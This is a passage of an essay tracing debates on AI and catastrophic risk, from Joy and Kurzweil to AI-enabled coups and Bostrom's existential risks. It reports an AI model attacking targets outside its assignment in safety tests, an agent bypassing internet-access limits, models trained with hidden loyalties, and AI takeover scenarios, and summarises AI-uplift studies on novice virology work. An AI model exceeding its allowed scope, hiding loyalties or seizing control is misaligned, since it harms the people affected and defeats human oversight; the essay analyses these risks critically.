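Most of this is sensible advice for approving a pesticide, but it works less well for the dangers Joy described, which nobody can prove in advance without causing them. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the yearly deaths from all causes. The rule about probability and size would rank that risk near the top, but triage would rank it below every proven danger, however small, until somebody proved it. More also tells decision-makers to put immediate threats before distant ones and irreversible harms before temporary ones, but he does not say how to rank a threat that is both distant and irreversible.

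He wanted people to learn by acting, which is how they have learned to use most technologies safely. For example, they made the first aircraft safer by studying crashes. Learning this way requires somebody to survive the mistake, so the burden of proof ought to depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Were the dangers real?

Other critics, including Gilder and his co-author Richard Vigilante, doubted that the dangers Joy feared were feasible. Toth-Fejel had once been depressed for months about grey goo, but recovered after learning how hard it would be to design. He noted that nobody had built a self-copying machine in the half century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one. He also thought that engineers who did build one could fairly easily make its instructions impossible to mutate.

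Kurzweil sided with Joy against critics of this kind. He thought they assumed progress would continue at its present rate, when the rate was rising. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring as much change as 20,000 years at the rate of progress in 2000. On the Extropians' list the following February, Yudkowsky also defended Joy against a subscriber who thought Joy had lost his mind, and wrote that the threats were all "more or less real".

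Accelerating progress in general doesn't show that any particular machine will work. The sceptics have been closer to right about nanotechnology so far, since Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely by about 2020 and it hasn't happened. Their case is much weaker for biology, because lethal germs can already spread round the world naturally. In 2002 American researchers made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and synthetic DNA. It was unclear how many other people could do the same.

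### Does the comparison with computer viruses hold?

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences would keep up with threats was the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, some people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy computer networks. Viruses and defences both became more sophisticated, and he estimated the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers.

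Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that it strengthened his case. Because the consequences are mild, people release computer viruses freely and defenders are relaxed about them. He argued that everybody would take a lethal replicator far more seriously. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), the record of a conference discussion, he predicted that the effort would be "hundreds of times more intense".

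Kurzweil is probably right that fewer people would release something lethal. But his figure for the damage is an average over many small failures, and a defence with an excellent average can still fail once. If defenders stop 99 out of every 100 attacks, the chance that at least one of fifty attacks succeeds is about 40 per cent. A computer virus that gets through destroys some files, but a deadly germ could kill millions of people. If a hundred times the effort made failures a hundred times rarer, the chance would fall to about 0.5 per cent. His argument therefore depends on the extra effort making defences correspondingly more reliable before the first serious attack.

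Computer defences have mostly improved after attacks. A virus infects one machine, analysts study it, and a company sends the cure to millions of others, perhaps within a day. The first machine's owner can restore the files from a backup, but doctors cannot restore a dead patient. Medicine also moves more slowly. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators did not authorise them until about eleven months later, when more than a million people had already died. The effort was as intense as Kurzweil could have hoped and saved a great many lives, but most of it began after the virus had spread.

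The comparison holds better for defences that people can set up beforehand. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, much as a mail server checks for malicious attachments. Monitoring sewage for new germs and improving building ventilation would also help against natural diseases, so the money would not be wasted if nobody ever attacked.

Software may also become a less comforting example. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against cyber attack switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The tests were simulations, and defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses. But the record of success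 Kurzweil cited comes from a period when attackers had to do most of the skilled work themselves.

### What novices can do with AI in a laboratory

AI could make Joy's lone attacker more dangerous by supplying expertise the attacker lacks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published test of this in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off.

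The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions each. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

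Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. AI users did somewhat better in four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. AI users also generally got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

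The transcripts help explain why the benefit was modest. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners could not spot the errors. People who used AI more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy someone's hand movements than to follow a written description.

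The trial's result counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, since almost no one finished the core sequence, even with a ready-made laboratory and two months of paid time. A real attacker would also have to find the equipment and materials, which the trial supplied.

However, the trial cannot show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Several generations of models have also appeared since the trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the leading models could do, particularly if somebody connects them to automated laboratory equipment. They also did not test people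 who already had some training.

AI has helped beginners much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that people had not yet learned to get the most out of them. The study had only 57 participants, and everyone knew whether they were using AI.

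The need for hands-on skill therefore still seems to protect people, but trained biologists already have that skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. That would make a disaffected scientist, like the one in Herbert's novel, a more likely danger than a complete beginner.

Newer models have not yet had a comparable public test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either a prerelease version of the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help, but the sample was small, one participant's result was an extreme outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also gives little evidence of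 how much either adds to an internet search. The company's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage in November 2026.

### From relinquishment to pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, made a milder proposal than Joy's. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to set a pace and promised to match that commitment.

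Others objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. That month OpenAI also said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

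Joy wanted people to leave some knowledge alone for good. Pacing would let them acquire it later, after more checks, which partly answers Kurzweil's complaint about patients who would never get their treatments. Max More could still object that people will die while they wait. Pacing is also easier to enforce than Joy's proposal as long as the leading work stays in a few large data centres, because Joy's inspectors would have had to visit laboratories of every size.

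A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead, so More's warning about disarming the responsible applies to pacing almost unchanged. Anthropic's first step, letting evaluators in, suits a company acting alone because it would lose some secrecy and perhaps some time, but much less than if it halted its research while its rivals continued. The other two steps need agreement, as Joy's proposal did.

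Slower AI development helps protect against a lone attacker only if somebody uses the extra time to improve defences. Two more years before a model can reliably guide an amateur through laboratory work would be valuable if DNA suppliers used the time to screen orders and governments used it to prepare vaccines.

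## Who would control a superintelligence: the debates of 2001 and 2002

Fourteen months after Joy's article appeared, the Extropians met in San Jose to discuss what would happen if nobody stopped the research. Their conference, EXTRO-5, ran from 15 to 17 June 2001, and the organisers wanted "useful, actionable conclusions", according to the Foresight Institute's *Extro-5*. One theme was whether machine intelligence was a threat or an opportunity. A planning message, *EXTRO-5*, split this theme into two questions, how to make sure a superintelligence is friendly and whether people could keep up with AIs. It also listed "Why relinquishment cannot work" as a topic, so the organisers had apparently already rejected Joy's case for relinquishment.

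### Three forecasts at EXTRO-5

On the panel, Anders Sandberg expected intelligence to rise gradually across society, through many specialised tools. An engineer might get software that finds the weak points in a bridge, and a doctor might get a program that suggests diagnoses. None of these tools would be a superintelligence, but a society with thousands of them might solve problems that no earlier society could. Nobody could seize an intelligence like that, because it would have no centre. The forecast fits his 1998 argument that trade and publication help followers keep up with leaders.

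The tools of the 2020s turned out to be much less specialised. One model can check a calculation, suggest a diagnosis and write software. A handful of companies train the best models, and hundreds of millions of people use them, so access has spread about as widely as Sandberg could have hoped. But a company can change or withdraw its model for all its users at once.

Peter Voss, an engineer and entrepreneur working on AI, thought machines would outpace even augmented people. This is plausible, because a programmer can change a program, compare it with the old version and delete the worse one within a day. Testing a brain implant requires volunteers, permission and months of follow-up, and the implant has to work with a brain that nobody designed. If Voss was right, augmented people could not oversee the machines for long.

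Marc Stiegler, a science fiction writer and software designer, pictured a worldwide network of markets that would absorb any lone superintelligence. A machine that needed materials or electricity would have to buy them with money it earned by selling whatever it did best. It would be one trader among millions, and the network as a whole would hold more knowledge than the machine did.

Voss objected to this picture, and his own forecast gives a reason to doubt it. A machine far ahead of everyone else might soon make most things for itself. Trade can benefit even a party that does everything better, because its time is limited, as when a brilliant surgeon hires a gardener. But a machine that can copy itself is much less short of time, so this reason to trade is weaker. Once it is strong enough, it may also find it easier to take what it wants than to trade for it.

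### Voss's dilemma

Voss pointed out that if a machine did pull far ahead, as he expected, and obeyed humans, as most people would want, its power would go to whichever group commanded it. He did not trust any group with that much power, and he feared governments more than the rich. An independent machine that was also benign might therefore be safer.

That last preference was common among Extropians, and it makes sense in ordinary life. A government has police, prisons and an army, while a rich man usually has to persuade people to sell him things. But an obedient superintelligence would remove much of this difference, because its owner could use it to design weapons and run the factories that make them. He would not need to persuade anybody, and he may soon take over the government.

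Voss's dilemma also leaves out the options between a machine that obeys a few people and one that obeys nobody. A machine could refuse illegal orders from anyone and accept changes to its goals only when a parliament and a court both approve, much as some bank vaults open only when two managers turn their keys. Somebody would still have to write those rules, and a majority can be cruel too.

The most serious difficulty is the assumption that an independent machine would be "benign". Builders who know how to give a machine good aims probably also know how to make it obey, and builders who can do neither will get an independent machine even if they don't want one. If builders make a small mistake in an obedient machine, they can order it to stop while they correct the mistake. An independent machine has no reason to stop unless its aims happen to include following such orders. Yudkowsky's work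 on Friendly AI was meant to solve this problem, which was still unsolved in 2001.

Even if the machine is independent, a powerful group of humans still exercises power earlier, when they decide what "benign" means and switch it on. A government could build an independent machine that sincerely served that government's idea of the good.

Which danger is greater depends on how bad each one is as well as how likely. Suppose a tyrant with an obedient machine would destroy a tenth of the value of humanity's future, and an independent machine with the wrong aims would destroy all of it. The independent machine is then the better bet only if it is less than a tenth as likely to go wrong as the obedient one. If the tyrant would destroy half the value, the independent machine must be less than half as likely to go wrong. Someone who thinks most tyrants would be merely greedy should want the machine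 to obey, while someone who expects a permanent torturer may reasonably side with Voss.

### Kurzweil's curves

Ray Kurzweil thought it was a mistake to see people and machines as rivals, because people would become the machines. He was confident because of what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. More and Kurzweil (2002) went through this reasoning in a February dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*.

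Kurzweil's simplest model has two quantities. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W* and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so knowledge grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. He added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so the doublings come closer together. By his count, computing power for the same money had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around mid-century and every year by 2002.

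Moravec had told him in 1999 that this was too pessimistic. If one invention halves the computation a task needs and another doubles chip speed, together they quadruple the result, so computing power should grow exponentially with knowledge. Under that assumption, the model makes computing power infinite on a particular date. The two men agreed that the truth lay between their assumptions, and that even *V* = *W*² would produce an infinity, because each doubling of knowledge would take about half as long as the one before.

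Any exponent above 1 gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. With *V* = *W*^1.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last, so all of them fit into about fifteen times the length of the first. Real computers would run out of matter and energy long before that. The example explains Kurzweil's remark that a rather subtle difference in assumptions separates a singularity that is a "wall", beyond which nobody can see, from one that is a "surge". He had no measurement precise enough to choose between them, and took the surge as his conservative case.

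In 1998, More had offered the surge as an alternative to the singularity. He now counted it as one kind of singularity and expected it around the middle of the century, though he thought it could come anytime from 2020 to 2100. Kurzweil expected a machine to converse enough like a human to pass the Turing test in 2029, and he expected the singularity around 2045. He estimated the computing power of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and thought $1,000 would buy that much around 2023.

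The leading graphics card for home computers in 2023 cost about $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, nearly 400 times fewer than forecast for the money. AI systems can use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap to a factor of about fifty. With exponential growth, even the larger error is fairly minor, since 400 times is less than nine doublings.

Most of More's doubts were about the pace of change outside chips. He thought, as he had in 1998, that businesses are slow to reorganise around new technology. He also thought that programming tools improved slowly, and that the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil replied that software productivity was also growing exponentially, doubling about every six years. This concedes much of More's point, because doubling every six years between 2002 and 2029 multiplies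 productivity by about 23, while doubling every year multiplies it by more than 130 million.

Kurzweil compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He said that farmers who plough with oxen have not slowed Intel down. He was right about Intel, but More was also concerned about the farmers. A woman who dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her a doctor does not benefit from progress elsewhere, and neither does a dissident whose government executes him. Kurzweil strongly agreed on this point. But the equations for *V* and *W* leave out who owns the computers, and the exponential growth they describe could continue under a dictatorship.

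### A merger instead of a rival

Kurzweil argued that there would be no separate rival to take control from humans. He asked More to call the coming period "post biological" instead of "post human", because he expected machine intelligence to come from human designs and from studying human brains. He predicted that people would put billions of tiny robots into the capillaries of their brains, think partly with machinery, and gradually become mostly machine.

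Kurzweil defended this in April 2002 at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto. Reason reported that around 100 people attended. His opponent was Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles. Christine Peterson explained in KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil to debate Stock on 'BioFuture vs. MachineFuture'* (2002) that Stock expected people to rework their biology through genetic engineering, while computers would become more intelligent but mostly remain separate from the human body. Kurzweil accepted the genetic engineering but thought machinery would soon matter more. According to the Foresight Institute's *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play*, he expected the nonbiological part of us to be far more powerful than the biological part by 2040.

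Yudkowsky (2002), who was in the audience, told the Extropians' list that Kurzweil had lost. By his account, Stock argued that pure AIs would have such an advantage over biology that they would advance far beyond people and leave them to their own resources. Stock thought people would stay biological because connecting brains to computers was too hard. Yudkowsky and others objected from the floor that it might not be too hard for the machines, which Stock agreed would exist and would want to help. Yudkowsky was disappointed that Kurzweil did not use this argument. Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, thought Kurzweil's arguments were more concrete but Stock's would appeal to many more people.

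The future Stock described is pleasant only if the machines that surpass us leave us our land and sunlight. Like Kurzweil, he assumed the machines would have goodwill toward us.

In June, Kurzweil and Vinge answered questions in an online chat (published as Vinge and Kurzweil (2002), *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*). Kurzweil said twice that AI was not "an alien invasion". He thought people who chose not to merge with the superintelligences would see them as transcendent servants, able to meet all human needs with a trivial part of their minds. The host, the science fiction editor Gardner Dozois, asked why such superior beings should bother. Vinge recalled Yudkowsky's simple answer that people had originally designed them to like us. Kurzweil said they would value their forebears, at least for a while, as we value things from our own past.

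People put their past in museums, but they have also melted down many old statues for the bronze. A liking that designers build in is a better reason than gratitude, though it depends on the designers knowing how to produce it.

When Dozois worried about people who could not keep up, Kurzweil answered that technology starts out unaffordable, then becomes expensive, then cheap, and finally free. He gave the example of mobile phones, which had recently been a sign of the power elite and would soon reach farmers in China and Mexico. But, as with Sandberg's leaders and followers, a falling price does not close the gap if the product keeps improving. If brain enhancements doubled in power every year and reached the poor five years late, the poor would always have a version one thirty-second as powerful as the newest. This lag hardly matters with phones, which people mainly use to talk to each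 other, but it could matter a lot if the enhancements help people outwit their rivals.

Vinge saw that merging humans with machines would not settle whom to trust. Dozois thought enhanced humans would be safer than pure machines, but Vinge replied that one could argue the reverse, because "We have so much bloody baggage". He was not sure whom he would trust as the first godlike human. If merging makes people powerful, the first to merge would be in the same position as Voss's owners, except that nobody could take the machine away from them without brain surgery.

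### A forecast with nothing to do

Yudkowsky, who also took part in the chat, asked Kurzweil and Vinge what they would most want to tell the first team to enhance a human or build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted there would be such a clear threshold, but suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge knew of no surefire safety advice, but he would bet that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

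A few days later, on 15 June, Yudkowsky (2002) complained to the SL4 list in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil's trend curves left no role for choice. He argued that if people can make a good singularity more likely by acting, they make it less likely by not acting. He thought Kurzweil heard any such suggestion as an attack on the inevitability of his curves and argued against it. Yudkowsky called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and the list's members "people with a cause".

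Yudkowsky was also baffled that Kurzweil expected superhuman AI by 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until about 2040. He had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil had answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's singularity was only ordinary industrial progress, which would produce superintelligent machines as it had produced cars.

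Kurzweil's model includes feedback, since more computing power produces more knowledge. Perhaps he thought the curve already accounted for clever machines. But he based it on a century in which human researchers did the thinking, and it is a large assumption that nothing changes when machines take over from them.

Kurzweil did leave some room for choice, despite the charge that he left none. He had argued for selective limits on dangerous research in his reply to Joy, and he told More that keeping the future infused with human values was something "we need to strive for", but he said little about how to do it. More had already warned him about "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the singularity as salvation that other people will deliver. More had noticed believers in life extension who neither exercised nor ate properly, because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time.

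Kurzweil's predictions have barely changed since. *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024) keeps 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expects tiny robots to connect the outer layer of our brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and repeated this in a lecture at MIT in October 2025. His date for human-level AI seemed wildly early to most people in 2002 but no longer does. His prediction of a merger looks weaker, because implants that connect a brain to a computer still require surgery and few people have one.

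If AI reaches human level well before brains can be connected to computers, then for some years it will be separate from nearly everyone, and somebody will own it. Kurzweil's thesis doesn't address that period, though what happens then may determine what follows.

### Coups with obedient machines

Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and the artist Natasha Vita-More debated AI again online after Yudkowsky's 2025 book. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that Voss introduced the discussion and Kurzweil contributed a short commentary. By then, other researchers had taken up the part of Voss's dilemma that concerns obedient machines.

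Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start, as Drexler did, from the fact that rulers depend on other people. Drexler had worried about what a whole state would do once it no longer needed them, whereas this report asks how one person, or a few, could take the state. It describes three ways in which AI could help:

- A head of state or other leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him.
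- Somebody inside an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to him while they pretend to serve the law.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the coup, design weapons or break into an army's robots.

A story in the report combines these. In 2030 the American government puts all its advanced AI work under one man, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. Reeves shares Voss's distrust of government and fears that the Pentagon will misuse a superintelligence, so he has the AIs build a hidden loyalty to him into every new system. Each generation passes it on to the next, and outside testers cannot find it. The army buys the systems. When the president escalates a conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House.

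Researchers have already built models that show a trained-in behaviour only when a particular signal appears, so the idea of a secret loyalty has some experimental support. Passing such a loyalty through several generations of models and then through an army's tests would be much harder. But a plotter may not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over thirty years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This estimate is a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

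The proposed remedies include audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what the leading systems can do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. They are meant to keep any one person from taking control alone. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power, but they hope a leader who never sees an easy opportunity will be less tempted to try.

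Readers of *AI-enabled coups* raised several objections in the comments. One thought that politicians who believed the warning might put their allies in charge of the AI companies. Another worried more about people outside the country that controls the AI, who would have no say even without a coup. A third suggested giving every model enough sense of right and wrong to resist a plotter, and never training one that does whatever its user asks. One of the authors found this plausible.

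That last suggestion is a step towards Voss's independent machine, and a commenter's reply explains the danger. Many people will always disagree with any set of values, so a machine determined to enforce its own would have to begin by taking over. If those values turned out to be terrible, nobody could reverse them. Refusing to help with a coup requires much less independence, just as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without claiming the right to govern it.

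### Which takeover would be worse?

More recently, Davidson (2025) has defended the comparison Voss made. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough note, he leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can watch them far more closely than anyone watches a child. He adds that a person willing to take over the world is likely to be unusually ruthless and may enjoy revenge.

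He gives the main counter-argument himself, which is that the comparison should be with an AI that has actually seized power, and whose training must therefore have failed. Its makers may have failed only to make it accept control, or they may also have failed to give it good aims. Future systems will also learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward getting things done more than kindness. An AI trained this way might fill the future with efficient work of no value to anybody. After reading *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought its arguments favoured the human.

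Another objection to worrying about coups assumes that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value, that an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and that the first would prevent the second. Anyone who puts the risk of AI takeover above 10 per cent should then welcome a human dictator. A co-author of the coup report replied that a plotter has to trust his machines completely, because most people oppose him and he cannot use them to keep the machines in check. If the machines do give him power, they were probably obedient all along and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so the coup would mostly have replaced a future in which nobody took over.

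This is a good reply, though a machine might also keep a dictator in power for as long as he was useful to it. A race with other countries could continue after the coup and lead to the AI takeover that the dictator was supposed to prevent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to the technology is automatically safe. It adds that anyone who predicts that concentration would permanently disempower people has to explain why the usual means of correction, such as courts and elections, would fail. The coup report tries to explain this, and its explanation is stronger for countries whose armies have replaced their soldiers than for countries whose armies have not.

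In 2026 a private company had to make a small version of the choice. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to everyone, because it could find and exploit software weaknesses largely by itself. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. In *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a writer new to AI governance calls this sensible but points out that one firm was deciding which institutions deserved protection, without agreed rules. The writer expects rival models to catch up, and then smaller groups could cause the kind of disruption that helps a coup. Until then, plotters would have a reason to pressure or infiltrate the company, and governments to demand control of the model, which is the outcome Voss feared most.

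## Bostrom on existential risk and a single world power

Voss hoped that an independent machine would be safer than one that obeyed a government. Nick Bostrom had pointed out in 1998 that a machine's goals come from its makers, and that those goals might determine the world's future. By 2006 he thought the world would probably come under one supreme authority, which could protect people better than any previous government or become a permanent tyranny.

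### The track hypothesis

In his comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom objected to the idea that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. If that were true, he argued, people would have no reason to try to shape that world. He expected people to create the first superintelligence or become it, so he thought they should be able to influence what it wants. Its technology would then let it make the world match its wishes.

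Bostrom's "track hypothesis" starts with the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. For each value, some arrangement of matter maximizes it. For pleasure, this is the universe with the greatest total pleasure. Bostrom suggested that history would get onto one of a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to one of these arrangements, and follow it to the end. People might know which track they were on without being able to work out what the result would look like or how it would feel to live there.

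Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He did not expect it to rebel in favour of a worthier goal, a tendency he considered at most a law of human psychology. He found it implausible only that anybody would choose to build such a mind. He therefore thought a superintelligence would have values its creators did not intend only if they made a serious mistake.

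Even if the creators of a superintelligence make no mistake, they can still want something terrible. A dictator whose machine does exactly what he intended has also set the world's course. The hypothesis assumes that a value is fixed and that a machine can maximise it, whereas most people want many things and change their minds. It also works best if there is only one superintelligence, or several that agree, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent ones competing. The biggest uncertainty is how easy it is to make the serious mistake, and Bostrom said little about that in 1998.

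### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom (2002) gave such mistakes much more attention in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted forever would count, but one that lasted ten years would not, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

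He divided existential disasters into four classes. Posthumans, in his usage, are beings with far greater capacities than present humans have.

| Class | What happens | Scenarios Bostrom placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear war; badly programmed superintelligence; an engineered virus |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government that stops technical progress; exhausted resources |
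| Shriek | Posthumans arise but realise only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded person who takes over; flawed superintelligence; a repressive world regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what people value | Evolution that rewards only efficiency |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period when anyone who got hold of the technology could kill everybody. Kurzweil had found the history of computer viruses reassuring, but Bostrom cited a more worrying case from biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated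 mouse and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published their results in the open literature.

Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list. In his example, somebody asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine's only goal is to find the answer, regardless of why people wanted it. A programmer could thus create a mind like the park bench builder by accident.

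Bostrom includes tyranny in two of his classes of existential risk. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that ruled the world and permanently stopped progress would cause a crunch. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals might cause a shriek, by imposing its own narrow values on an otherwise advanced world.

Bostrom admitted that what counts as a shriek depends on what people consider desirable. The same problem affects crunches. Someone who does not want to become posthuman may not see why a comfortable society of ordinary humans lasting a million years should count as a catastrophe. Bostrom later offered an improved classification in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

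Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure has no time limit and covers all four classes of disaster, including those that leave people alive. He called it a subjective opinion and showed no calculation. He wrote that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention.

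### Force as a last resort

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. Max More had argued that survival was not enough. Bostrom's rule partly accommodates this view, because Bostrom also counted a permanent end to progress as an existential disaster.

To follow the rule, Bostrom wanted people to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. He also accepted the use of force in an extreme case. Suppose a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and other laboratories will soon catch up. He thought responsible nations would then have to persuade every country to accept monitoring, and threaten or attack any that refused. In this situation, he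 considered merely deciding to continue without adequate regulation an act of aggression, more dangerous than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

The argument is strong if the attackers know all these facts, but governments rarely do. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have. A country that expects such an attack also has a reason to finish its weapons sooner. A coalition that can force everybody else to accept monitoring already has much of the power of a world government.

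### Superintelligence first, and for whom

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people should try to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could help them survive other dangers, for example by quickly designing defences against self-replicating nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

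Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of survival is 70 per cent. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above 44 per cent, people would have done better to take their time. Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", and these two aims can conflict. Nobody has built an assembler since, so his main reason for haste has not yet applied, though engineered disease could replace nanotechnology in the argument.

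Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival. He expected it to develop, among other technologies, weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Its top goal would therefore matter enormously, and he wanted that goal to be friendliness, in the sense of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. He also expected the goal to last. He wrote that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. Likewise, a machine will not deliberately change its top goal, because it would then achieve less of the goal it has now.

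This is reassuring only if the goal is good. By 2003 the example had changed from park benches to paperclips, and Bostrom expected that a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal.

Bostrom also warned that the makers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He thought at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. The exact division would not matter much, because even a tiny share might be enough for a very long and very good life. This gives selfish builders a reason to be generous, since they would give up almost nothing, but no reason to share control. Unless the machine guarantees everyone's share, its owners could later take those shares back.

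### One authority at the top

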